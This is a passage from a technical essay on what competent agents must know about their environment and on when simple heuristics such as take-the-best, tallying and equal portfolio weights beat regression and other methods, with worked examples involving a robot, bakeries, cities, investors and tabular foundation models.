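$$I(\text{environment};\,\text{optimal policy}) = \log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m \text{ bits}.$$

The result is the same for any reward that varies between states, and for agents that add up rewards over a fixed period, discount later rewards or maximise the long-run average. It also covers an agent that cares only about the next step, provided it could start in any state. This is consistent with the exemption for myopic agents, because the bits come from the ranking of actions.

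For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy contains about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, since each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 20 probabilities that must add up to one. The policy therefore contains about one bit for every 41 parameters, while describing a single parameter well takes several bits. An agent would have to be optimal for at least 41 different rewards before its policies could supply even one bit per parameter. An agent that meets Richens and colleagues' standard at ever greater depths reveals every parameter to any desired precision, because it must achieve such a wide variety of goals.

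The uniform prior is a strong assumption. Under it, every action can lead to every state in almost every environment, and the names of the actions mean nothing. In a real building, we know in advance that going clockwise doesn't take the robot anticlockwise. Suppose the robot is rewarded for being in C, and we know the layout and are unsure only how often the door from A to B sticks. The robot should go clockwise from B and anticlockwise from D and A, however badly the door sticks. From C, both directions are equally good. We therefore learn nothing about the door from the policy, although we would have learned four bits under a uniform prior over environments with four states and two actions.

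Harwood and colleagues partly address this. They prove that *n* log *m* is exact for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, and an upper bound for other continuous priors, so prior knowledge of an environment can only lower the figure. The 46 bits are therefore best read as the most anyone could learn from the optimal policy for a single reward. In a familiar kind of environment, the true figure may be far lower.

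The figure can fall for another reason, as the wall-following robot shows. The robot uses the same rule in every maze, so we learn nothing about a particular maze from the rule. We could learn something about the walls from a list of its moves at every position, but that information comes from the robot's sensor as it moves. In Harwood and colleagues' setting, a state is only a label with no information about what actions will do there, so the agent's policy has to supply that information.

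### Agents that must cope with change

All these theorems concern a fixed environment. Richens and Everitt's earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), studies agents that must cope with *distribution shift*, a change in the environment between training and use. It proves that any agent that performs near-optimally under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which describes which variables influence which. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. As in the theorem about goals, an outsider can recover the model from the agent's policy.

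A causal model contains more than transition probabilities. In a greenhouse where the heater is on exactly when the fan is running, the heater may switch on the fan, or the fan may switch on the heater. A robot that knows how each of its actions changes the pair can pursue any goal in this greenhouse without knowing which is true. But if someone jams the fan, the robot needs to know, because the heater will keep working if it controls the fan and stop if the fan controls it.

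Richens and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Even exact transition probabilities don't determine what causes what among things that happen at the same moment. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know*, they also don't generally determine *counterfactuals*, such as whether the robot would have got through the door on a particular occasion if it had gone the other way.

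The theorem about shifts relies on a large set of shifts, just as the theorem about goals relies on many goals. It also assumes the agent is told which shift has occurred. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops this assumption and derives a weaker requirement. If two environments call for incompatible actions in the same state, an agent that does well in both must reach that state remembering something that distinguishes them. If one action is good enough in both, the agent doesn't need to tell them apart there.

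Suppose our robot might be in either of two buildings, one with the door from A to B nearly jammed and the other with the door from A to D nearly jammed. On its way from A to C it must remember which building it is in, which takes only one bit, but it doesn't need to know how often either door opens. To show that an agent's memory contains the probabilities themselves, the paper has to add "probe" goals that test predictions of the next state, and assume that the memory is good enough to evaluate them.

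### Are the required goals natural?

Harwood and colleagues call the goals in the original theorem unnatural, and give this as a reason for studying rewards instead. For example, nobody asks a robot to go through a door at most six times in ten. Cifuentes' proof for blind agents strengthens the criticism. With no time limit, the agent doesn't need to navigate intelligently. The goals test little beyond whether it can judge which of two events is more likely, so a robot that wandered at random but always bet correctly would count as perfectly competent.

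Richens and colleagues reasonably reply that their proof needs only a small set of goals for each probability, and that they expect many other sets of tasks would also work. The maintenance robot's ordinary work might provide one. Whether the robot should attempt the repair depends on how likely the repair is to work and how likely the robot is to find an engineer. If the chance of finding an engineer varies from day to day, the robot faces something like the series of lotteries, and its choices over many days would reveal how likely it thinks the repair is to succeed.

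But they would reveal only the chance that the *whole* repair succeeds. The robot could learn that number by counting how often its past repairs had worked, without knowing which step usually goes wrong. So ordinary tasks may well force an agent to know some probabilities, but these can summarize long stretches of activity rather than give a full account of how the environment behaves at each step. Recovering the full account requires goals that test each step separately.

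### Does the agent use what it knows?

Like other proofs about policies, the theorem shows only that a model can be recovered, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that the agent plans with one. A robot could answer the questions about the door by looking up a stored number, such as "switch at six". That number is an estimate of the door's reliability, whether or not any part of the robot uses it as one.

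A table covering every goal would be enormous, because the number of possible goals grows faster than exponentially with depth. An agent with limited storage would do far better to keep one estimate for each transition and compute its choices from them. This is a good reason to expect very general agents to have something like a usable model. However, it relies on the further assumption that storage is limited, and only research on the internals of networks can confirm that such agents have one.

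The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent as general as it requires must learn how the world behaves, which Brooks hoped agents could avoid. Model-free training might still produce such an agent if it supplied enough information, so the theorem doesn't fully support their conclusion that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. It also doesn't show whether a model-based design would get there sooner.

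The method can be used to inspect AI systems without access to their internals, but someone must give the agent a long series of unusual goals. The test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Finding the switching point among 50 tries takes about six questions for each combination, or roughly 12,000 in all. The method can also miss knowledge that the agent has. An agent with an accurate model but a poor planner would make bad choices, and estimates based on those choices would be inaccurate.

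### Agents that are good at only a few things

Many useful agents have only one task or a few, so the theorem about many goals doesn't apply to them. A wall-follower that always finds the exit may be very bad at reaching any other point in the maze, and so fail the theorem's standard of competence. The calculation for a single reward covers narrow agents, but only optimal ones, and Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies for future work.

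According to the theorem about many goals, competence at long goals requires accurate transition probabilities, so nobody can guarantee that competence in environments where the probabilities can't be learned. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion, and list limited data, complexity and unpredictability among the obstacles. These are the features of Savage's large worlds. A model-based agent can't meet the theorem's standard in such worlds either, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to an agent that follows a simple rule.

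## When ignoring information improves prediction from scarce, noisy data

A model built from a few noisy observations will be partly wrong, and acting on it may be worse than following a rule that ignores most of them. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), use the term *less-is-more effect* for cases where extra information or computation lowers accuracy even when obtaining it takes no effort. People had usually defended simple rules as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy. A less-is-more effect is a stronger reason to use them, since even an agent with unlimited time would do better with the simple rule.

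### Two heuristics and a regression

Suppose we want to judge which of two cities, T and U, has more inhabitants. Our only cues are three yes-or-no facts about each city, and we know the populations of four other cities.

| City | Population | Airport | Top football team | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 900,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Q | 600,000 | yes | no | yes |
| R | 300,000 | no | yes | no |
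| S | 100,000 | no | no | yes |
| T | unknown | yes | no | no |
| U | unknown | no | yes | yes |

*Take-the-best* consists of three rules:

1. Search: look at the cues in order of validity.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Decision: choose the city that has the feature.

The validity of a cue is its success rate among the known pairs in which it makes a prediction:

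$$v = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{correct predictions} + \text{wrong predictions}}.$$

The four known cities form six pairs. In four of these pairs, only the larger city has an airport, and in the other two the cities don't differ on this cue, so the airport cue has a validity of 1. The football team cue identifies the larger city in three of the four pairs where it differs (0.75), and the university cue does so in two of three (0.67). Of T and U, only T has an airport, so take-the-best chooses T without using the other cues.

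*Tallying* gives every cue equal weight, so it chooses U by two cues to one. To use it, we need to know only the direction of each cue, for example that having a university suggests a larger population.

The standard statistical method, multiple linear regression, finds the weights that best reproduce the known populations. Here it gives 500,000 inhabitants for an airport, 300,000 for a team and 100,000 for a university. These weights reproduce all four populations exactly and predict 500,000 for T and 400,000 for U. If S had 250,000 inhabitants instead of 100,000, the four cities would still be in the same order, so neither heuristic would change its answer. But the regression weights would become 350,000, 300,000 and 250,000, and regression would predict that U is larger. The fit would again be perfect, because three weights and a constant can reproduce any four populations.

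### Fitting and prediction in 20 data sets

In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights could predict almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. When Dawes presented the results, distinguished members of the audience called them "impossible". The early comparisons were biased in favour of equal weights, because only regression was tested on fresh data.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They used 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook, on topics from high-school dropout rates to the sleep of mammals. They repeatedly fitted each method to part of a data set and tested it on the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that regression was the most accurate of the three methods on the data used for fitting but the least accurate on new data. Take-the-best was the most accurate on new data, followed by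 tallying. The differences were modest, with all average accuracies between about 68 and 78 per cent, but experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do five to ten percentage points worse than regression.

Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, against 7.7 for the other methods. It looks up fewer cues only at the time of the decision, because it must first calculate the validity of every cue to rank them. The study converted numerical cues into yes-or-no ones by splitting them at the median, which discarded detail that regression might have used.

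### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's expected squared error into three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = (\text{bias})^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

When a method makes predictions from many different samples of the same environment, its *bias* is the gap between its average prediction and the truth. Its *variance* measures how much its predictions differ from one sample to another. *Noise* is the unpredictability that remains however good the method is.

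Suppose two bakeries sell an average of 52 and 48 loaves a day, each with a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who doesn't know these averages could estimate each one from that shop's own sales. This method has no bias, and after *n* days its variance is 100/*n*. The forecaster could also ignore which shop is which and use one pooled average for both. This forecast is off by two loaves on average, a squared bias of 4, but it uses twice as many observations, so its variance is 50/*n*.

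| Days observed in each shop | Separate: bias² + variance | Pooled: bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| 12 | 0 + 8.3 = 8.3 | 4 + 4.2 = 8.2 |
| 13 | 0 + 7.7 = 7.7 | 4 + 3.8 = 7.8 |
| 50 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Noise adds 100 to every total. Pooling predicts better for the first 12 days and worse after that. If the standard deviation were 20, pooling would predict better until day 50. The shops differ by the same amount in both cases, so to choose a method we need to know how much data there is and how noisy it is, as well as the structure of the environment.

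*Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) gives a real example of such a reversal. The task is to work out where a burglar lived from the locations of 15 burglaries they committed in Baltimore County. One method predicts that the burglar lived at the average position of the crimes. Another assumes that burglars offend less often further from home, and calculates the probability that the burglar lived in each part of the map. With all 15 locations, the probability map was almost exactly right, while the average was about 1.5 kilometres off. But when Brighton drew smaller random samples of the crimes, the average was more accurate for samples of fewer than nine. The example illustrates how the two errors trade off, but it covers only one burglar, so it doesn't show which method is better for detectives.

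Gigerenzer and Brighton also measured the bias and variance of take-the-best in two artificial environments. They compared it with a "greedy" version that accounts for how the cues are related by recalculating each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. In the table of cities, the airport cue leaves two pairs undecided, P with Q and R with S. The university cue distinguishes only R from S and gets that pair wrong, so its validity drops from 0.67 to zero because of a single pair. Estimates based on so little data vary a lot between samples.

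Take-the-best beat the greedy version in the environment where every cue was always right when it distinguished two options, but lost in the one where the cues were uncorrelated. Take-the-best had almost no bias in either environment, so the difference came mainly from variance. An environment can therefore match a heuristic's assumptions and still favour a more complex method.

### When tallying works

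In 1975, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth tried to identify when tallying works well. Gigerenzer and Brighton summarise their conditions as low predictability (a linear model accounts for no more than about half of the variation in whatever is being predicted), few objects per cue (at most ten), and correlated cues. The table of cities has four known cities and three cues, far below the limit of ten objects per cue.

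The first two conditions make the weights hard to estimate, just as noise and a short sales record did for the bakeries. Correlation between cues also makes the weights hard to estimate. If nearly every city with an airport also has a university, only the few exceptions help show how much each cue matters separately. Equal weights also reduce accuracy less in this case, because moving weight from one cue to the other changes few predictions.

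### Dividing money equally

Investors face the same problem. In 1952 Harry Markowitz derived the best way to divide money among assets for an investor who cares only about the average and variance of returns. To use his result, an investor must estimate each asset's expected return and variance, and how each pair of assets moves together, which takes 350 estimates for 25 assets. The heuristic alternative, 1/*N*, puts an equal share into each of the *N* assets and needs no estimates.

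*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of a paper published in 2009, compared the equal split with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. It used three measures: return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would consider equally good, and the amount of trading required. None of the models was consistently better than the equal split on any measure, even though several were designed to cope with estimation error.

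In one of their examples, two assets each have a true expected return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half and half. An investor who overestimates the first asset's return as 9 per cent and follows Markowitz's method will put 635 per cent of the money into that asset, financed by a bet of 535 per cent against the other. The true expected return of this portfolio is still 8 per cent, but its volatility is about 26 per cent, so the investor takes on more risk for no extra expected return.

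DeMiguel and colleagues then calculated how much data Markowitz's basic method would need to beat the equal split. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) explicitly proposes the equal split as a benchmark, not as a recommended strategy. It predicts that optimisation will win when the data cover a long period, there are few assets, and the best portfolio is much better than an equal one. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) later proved that the equal split becomes optimal as the number of assets grows, provided that a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks cancel out. It also found that an investor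 with few assets can beat the equal split by combining it with an estimated portfolio.

### Stronger rivals

The early competitions compared take-the-best only with regression and its approximations. These methods assume that the effects of cues add up, so they could be easy to beat if that assumption is false. *Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) tested take-the-best against more flexible methods: two that judged a new pair by its similarity to remembered pairs, a small neural network, and a method that built decision trees. The task was to compare the populations of 83 German cities using nine yes-or-no cues. Take-the-best was ahead when the methods were trained on few of the comparisons and slightly behind when they were trained on most of them. Chater and colleagues concluded that its accuracy was not a strong reason to think that people use it.

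Their test included the comparisons that the methods had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton reanalysed the task in 2006 and scored only new cases, take-the-best beat every rival at every sample size. Brighton and Gigerenzer report in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012) that take-the-best also led at most or all sample sizes on data about house prices, mammal lifespans and Galápagos biodiversity.

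Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), obtained a different result for house prices. Take-the-best beat regression after training on 20 pairs of houses but lost to it after 100. Both the competing model and the test differed from those of Brighton and Gigerenzer. They varied the number of houses in the training sample, whereas Parpart and colleagues split the 231 possible pairs of 22 houses into training and test sets. With 100 training pairs, each house appears in about nine of them, so the test pairs mostly involve familiar houses. An agent that often meets the same objects in new combinations may therefore benefit less from take-the-best than one that often meets new objects.

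### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Parpart and colleagues' main criticism is that heuristics succeed because of the assumptions built into them, and that ignoring information has no advantage in itself. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* expresses what one assumes before seeing the data. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change one's mind.

Their first model starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that minimise

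$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \theta\|w\|^2,$$

where *X* contains the cues and *y* the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalises large weights. Setting θ to zero gives ordinary regression. Increasing θ is equivalent to strengthening a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the direction of every cue is known. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the data lose all influence and the weights shrink towards zero together, until they are equal in proportion to one another. Only their relative sizes matter when choosing between two options, so the result is tallying.

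In a second model, the prior suppresses only information about how cues relate to each other. When the prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on its validity, and letting the cue with the largest weight decide gives take-the-best. The prior makes the model ignore correlations between cues, but the reliance on a single cue comes from the decision rule that Parpart and colleagues added. When they combined the same prior with a rule that counts cues, they got tallying.

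On each of Czerlinski's 20 data sets, both models did best with a prior of intermediate strength. Ordinary regression beat tallying when both were given the directions of the cues in advance, so tallying's earlier lead depended on regression getting some directions wrong.

The bakeries show why an intermediate prior helps. Pooling acts like an infinitely strong prior that the shops are identical, while separate averages use no prior. A compromise moves each shop's estimate part of the way from the pooled average to the shop's own average. After five days the best compromise moves 29 per cent of the way, and its error before noise is 12.9, compared with 14 for pooling and 20 for separate averages. After 50 days it moves 80 per cent of the way, and its error is 1.8, compared with 5 for pooling and 2 for separate averages.

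But finding the best compromise requires knowing how different the shops really are, and a forecaster with five days of sales doesn't know that. Moving 80 per cent of the way after five days would give an error of 16.6, which is worse than pooling. The forecaster doesn't need to find the exact best compromise, though, since any move of less than 57 per cent beats pooling.

Parpart and colleagues likewise identified the best priors by comparing their accuracy on the test data. Better priors therefore existed, but someone with only ten or twenty comparisons might not have been able to choose them. Brighton defends heuristics on related grounds, arguing that a Bayesian answer is optimal only relative to an assumed model of the environment, and that sometimes nobody knows enough to specify one.

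The two sides agree about most of the statistics. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite ridge regression as a method that gains accuracy by accepting some bias. Parpart and colleagues are right that simplicity isn't what makes a heuristic accurate. A heuristic is still sensible when nobody knows how strong the prior should be, although someone with experience of many similar problems might know.

One of Brighton's examples, predicting which of a shop's customers will buy again, supports this. A simple rule predicts that anyone who has bought nothing for a fixed period, such as nine months, won't return. For clothing customers, this rule was right 83 per cent of the time, while a detailed statistical model was right 75 per cent of the time. Experienced managers had chosen the period, so the rule drew on far more data than the 40 weeks of purchases used to fit the model.

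### Models pretrained on millions of tables

A neural network can now acquire this kind of experience in training. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a *tabular foundation model*, a network that makes predictions from a new table of data without further training. According to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), its developers trained it on artificial tables generated by randomly constructed systems of cause and effect. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the first version was trained on millions of tables and that the aim was to approximate Bayesian inference. The artificial tables are in effect the prior, which favours the kinds of relationship the designers thought realistic but is far more complex than equal weights.

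Simple heuristics now need to be compared with tabular foundation models. For decades the standard choice for tables was gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that tabular foundation models have overtaken them on the usual benchmarks for small and medium-sized data sets. The most relevant test for heuristics is in *TabICLv2* (2026), which gave each method only 16 examples from each of 220 data sets. Two pretrained models, RealTabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, took the top two places, ahead of every traditional method, even though TabICLv2 had been trained only on tables with at least 300 training examples.

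Pretrained models do not always predict best. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on a data set about piracy. Two versions of TabPFN scored 0.60 and 0.68. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found that, on two large collections of intensive-care records, boosted trees outscored TabPFN-3 by about 0.03 on the same scale. It also found that halving TabPFN-3's depth changed its score by no more than 0.003 on any of eight medical data sets. Much of the network was therefore unnecessary for those predictions, though it may have mattered in training.

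The test with 16 examples did not include take-the-best or tallying. They probably would not regularly beat the pretrained models on ordinary tables, because they beat regression by only a few points and intermediate priors beat them on all 20 of the original data sets. A fair comparison would vary the number of examples within each data set rather than compare small data sets with large ones, which, as *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out, also differ in other ways, such as the number of cues.

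The older results still show that a simple rule can beat a flexible method that starts with no useful assumptions, but they no longer establish that a simple rule is the best option when data are scarce, at least where the new problem resembles those in the pretraining.

### Few examples after vast training

An AI system trained on a huge amount of data may still have very few examples of what it now has to predict. Its training gives it a prior, and how much that prior helps depends on how similar the new situation is to the ones it trained on.

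Suppose our robot moves to a new building. In earlier buildings, doors opened 95 per cent of the time, and the robot uses that experience as a prior worth 20 tries, 19 of them successful. It tries a new door twice and fails once. From those two tries alone, it would estimate that the door opens half the time, and a planner using that estimate might take a long, needless detour. With the prior, the robot estimates 20/22, or about 91 per cent, which is much closer to the truth if the door is like the others. But if the door really opens only half the time, the prior is misleading. After 20 tries, ten of them successful, the robot would still estimate 29/40, or about 73 per cent.

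A robot that treated all doors alike and always took the shortest route would choose well in an ordinary building without estimating anything. But it would never learn that a door was faulty, however often it failed to get through.

With few examples, a heuristic and a complex predictor with a strong prior can make the same choices. An AI system that seems to be counting cues in an unfamiliar task might contain a tallying rule, or it might contain a richer predictor that doesn't yet have enough evidence to weight the cues differently. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar connection in psychology, proposing that people discover heuristics by learning across many problems with limited computation. We can try to tell which kind of system we have by giving it more examples in which one cue is clearly more reliable than the others.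 A fixed tallying rule will keep counting the cues equally, while a predictor that can still learn will begin to favour the reliable one.

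## When one cue decides as well as all of them together

Pooling the two bakeries' sales stopped being the better method once the forecaster had enough data. In some environments, a heuristic does as well as other methods no matter how much data they use, because the information it ignores could not have changed the choice.

For the cities, the airport at first had a larger regression weight than the football team and the university combined, so those two cues could never reverse a choice based on airports, and take-the-best had to agree with regression. When S had 250,000 inhabitants, the other two cues together outweighed the airport, and the two methods disagreed about T and U.

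### When later cues cannot reverse the choice

Suppose we know the right weight for every cue. Number the cues from the largest weight to the smallest, with all weights positive, and let $d_i$ be the difference between options A and B on cue *i*. The weighted rule chooses A if

$$w_1d_1 + w_2d_2 + \dots + w_kd_k > 0.$$

Weights are *noncompensatory* if each is larger than the sum of all the weights after it:

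$$w_i > w_{i+1} + \dots + w_k.$$

The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. If the cues are yes-or-no facts, the cues after the first distinguishing one can't outweigh it, even if they all point the other way. Take-the-best therefore always agrees with the weighted rule, provided it checks the cues from the largest weight to the smallest. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, credit the proof to Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage.

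The weights 5, 4, 3 and 1 do not meet the condition. An option with only the first cue scores 5, while one with the second and third scores 7. Take-the-best wrongly chooses the first option.

Such errors can be rare. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 options, which form 120 pairs. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 1, the weighted rule ties on four of these pairs, and take-the-best chooses the better option in 112 of the other 116.

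Most of those pairs are easy because one option *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Every set of positive weights then favours the dominant option, as does take-the-best with the cues in any order. Dominance settles 65 of the 120 pairs.

*Cumulative dominance* is a weaker condition that settles many more. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, explains it with two piles of coins. One has six dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two dimes, and the other has three, five and one. The first pile doesn't dominate, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But if we count from the most valuable coin downwards, it is always ahead: 6 against 3, then 10 against 8, then 12 against 9. It must be worth more, and we can tell this without knowing what any of the coins is worth, as long as we know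 their order. The algebra is a rearrangement of the weighted sum:

$$(w_1-w_2)\,d_1 + (w_2-w_3)(d_1+d_2) + \dots + w_k(d_1+\dots+d_k).$$

The weights decrease, so every factor containing them is positive. If no running total of the differences is negative and at least one is positive, the whole sum is positive.

Cumulative dominance settles 110 of our 120 pairs for any set of decreasing weights. Take-the-best is right in all 110, and tallying is either right or tied. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, describe a committee that is filling a job and agrees on which qualities matter most, but not on how much each one matters. If one candidate cumulatively dominates the rest, the committee can choose that candidate without settling the weights. The paper shows that cumulative dominance remains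 fairly common as the number of cues grows, while simple dominance becomes rare and so can't explain why take-the-best does well with many cues.

An agent in such an environment can choose perfectly without knowing much about it. With four noncompensatory cues, it needs only their order and directions. There are 384 possible combinations of these, so recording one takes less than nine bits. The agent would choose the same way if the weights were 100, 10, 5 and 1 instead of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so an outsider could not recover the weights from its choices.

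### How often natural data have these structures

Şimşek looked for all three structures in 51 data sets, from biology to sport, each with 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues. The weighted rule was a regression that penalized large weights, tested on objects it had not been fitted to. Şimşek ran the analysis on the original cues, most of them numerical, and again after splitting each numerical cue at its median into a yes-or-no cue. The figures are averages over the data sets.

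| | Original cues | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs settled by dominance | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs settled by cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| Decisions in which the first distinguishing cue agrees with the weighted rule | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy of that cue alone, relative to the weighted rule | 93.5% | 97.6% |

Noncompensatory weights were much less common: on average, only 17 per cent of the rules fitted to a data set had them, and in 32 of the 51 data sets almost none did. The first cue still agreed with the weighted rule nearly all the time, because only particular combinations of the later cues can overturn it. Take-the-best made only four errors with the weights 5, 4, 3 and 1 for the same reason.

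Results varied widely around the averages. With the original cues, the first-cue rule was 11 per cent more accurate than the weighted rule in one data set and only about half as accurate in another. The results with yes-or-no cues were better, but splitting the cues lowered the weighted rule's own accuracy from 79 to 74 per cent. The dominance figures also include pairs with identical cues, where every method has to guess.

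Hogarth and Karelaia propose testing how much a heuristic adds by comparing it with a rule that chooses the dominant option if there is one and otherwise guesses. They found that take-the-best did not do much better than this rule when the data were noisy. In Şimşek's yes-or-no data, a similar rule reached 87 per cent of the weighted rule's accuracy. Much of a heuristic's apparent success therefore comes from pairs that almost any sensible method would get right.

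Şimşek's first-cue rule also took its cue order and directions from the fitted weighted rule, so an agent without a fitted rule still has to learn which cue to check first. The study measured how much of a good rule an agent can discard, and Şimşek notes that it did not test any particular heuristic.

### Learning which cue to use

In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) studied that problem in 63 data sets, most of them from Şimşek's and Czerlinski's collections. They trained each method on half the objects and tested it on comparisons among the rest.

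| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single best cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

The single-cue rule guesses whenever its cue doesn't distinguish the options, yet it was only 1.3 percentage points behind regression. One reason is that two objects rarely have the same value on a numerical cue, so the first cue is nearly always enough to decide. Take-the-best is then almost the same rule.

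When the methods had seen only a few pairs, tallying was generally the most accurate. It needs only the direction of each cue, and Şimşek and Buckmann show that directions are quick to learn. Take a cue that is right in 80 per cent of the pairs where it distinguishes the options. After seeing one such pair, we have an 80 per cent chance of inferring the right direction, so our chance of judging the next pair correctly is

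$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

After three pairs the chance of a correct decision is 0.74, and after five it is 0.77, close to the maximum of 0.80. In general, a single informative pair gives at least 83 per cent of a cue's maximum accuracy. Take-the-best also has to identify the best cue, and choosing the wrong one affects most of its decisions, whereas in a tally the other cues can outvote one that points the wrong way.

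Comparisons with stronger methods gave broadly similar results. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) tested heuristics on 56 data sets against methods that included random forests, which average many decision trees. The heuristics were on average a few percentage points less accurate than the best method, a small but real loss where computation is limited. These comparisons predate the pretrained models that now perform best on small tables.

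### Who chose the cues?

The data came from textbooks, online repositories, statistics competitions, research papers and scientists who had collected measurements in the field. Somebody had already decided which variables were worth recording before any method was applied to the data. A table of house prices has columns for floor area and location, but not for the colour of the front door, because people already know which features matter.

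This selection probably helps simple rules, though some more than others. If every recorded cue is related to the outcome, good options will tend to be good on several cues, which makes dominance more common. Removing the useless cues may also leave cues of similar importance, which suits tallying better than take-the-best.

Some evidence suggests that a few cues usually have most of the weight. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) measured how unevenly the weights are spread in classification problems, using the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of income inequality in economics. It is zero when all the weights are equal and rises as fewer cues dominate. The average was 0.45 for a standard collection of real problems and 0.32 for artificial ones. But these are again problems that people had already turned into tables.

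A robot's camera supplies millions of pixel values, and no single pixel reveals whether a door is open. The robot could still follow a one-cue rule such as "take this route if the door is open", but it would first have to work out from the image whether the door is open. The success of one-cue rules on tables of data suggests that an agent with a good state representation may need only a very simple rule for acting on it. It doesn't imply that an agent working from raw observations can do without such a representation.

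### Networks trained under a complexity limit

In all these studies, people supplied the heuristics. Binz and colleagues tested whether neural networks would learn them through training. They trained the networks on many short tasks, each with ten choices between two options described by four numerical cues. After each choice, the network received feedback on which option had been better. The cue weights changed from task to task, so the network had to learn to infer them from a few examples.

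The networks were trained to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \beta \times \text{description length},$$

where the description length is roughly the number of bits needed to store the network and β sets how much each bit costs. With β at zero, complexity costs nothing. Binz and colleagues compared three environments, which differed in what the network could take for granted about the cues.

| What always holds in the environment | With a complexity limit | Without one |
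|---|---|---|
| Cues appear in order of importance | Relies on one cue | Leans towards one cue at first, then often combines several |
| Higher cue values are always better | Weights all cues equally | Close to equal weights at first, then less equal |
| Neither | Weights each cue separately | Weights each cue separately |

These results make sense given what a small network has to learn in each case. When the most important cue is always in the same place, the network can ignore the others and use feedback only to learn that cue's direction. When all the directions are known, it can add up the cues without learning anything from feedback. When neither condition holds, every cue might matter in either direction, so the network can't use either shortcut.

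Human volunteers behaved similarly in a game about competitions between aliens. Relying on one cue best explained the choices of 23 of the 28 people who knew the cues' order of importance, and weighting the cues equally best explained the choices of all 24 who knew the cues' directions. Another 27 people knew neither and played a simpler version with two cues. The complexity-limited network, which combined both cues, best explained the choices of 22 of them.

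This is good evidence that training can produce a familiar heuristic that nobody programmed, but weaker evidence that it does so because the environment has the structures Şimşek measured. Binz and colleagues drew the weights from the same bell curve in all three environments, then reordered the cues or reversed their directions where necessary. Weights like 8, 4, 2 and 1 were therefore no more common where the network relied on one cue. It relied on one cue there because using several, though more accurate, would have taken more bits. Binz and colleagues conclude that adaptation to the environment is not enough to produce heuristics without a limit on resources.

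The design also made the heuristics easier to find. The network output the weights for a weighted sum, so relying on one cue and weighting all cues equally were two of the few kinds of strategy it could express. The complexity measure favoured networks with few active connections, which made ignoring a cue an obvious way to reduce complexity. A network free to use any strategy might do so in some other way.

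*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) presents a theoretical model of an agent that is unsure how far to trust its cues and incurs a penalty for each one it uses. Stopping after one cue is best over a wider range of conditions when validity falls steeply from the first cue to the next. With yes-or-no cues, though, the range is narrow, and small changes in the agent's uncertainty make it better to use no cues or many.

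### Training without an explicit limit

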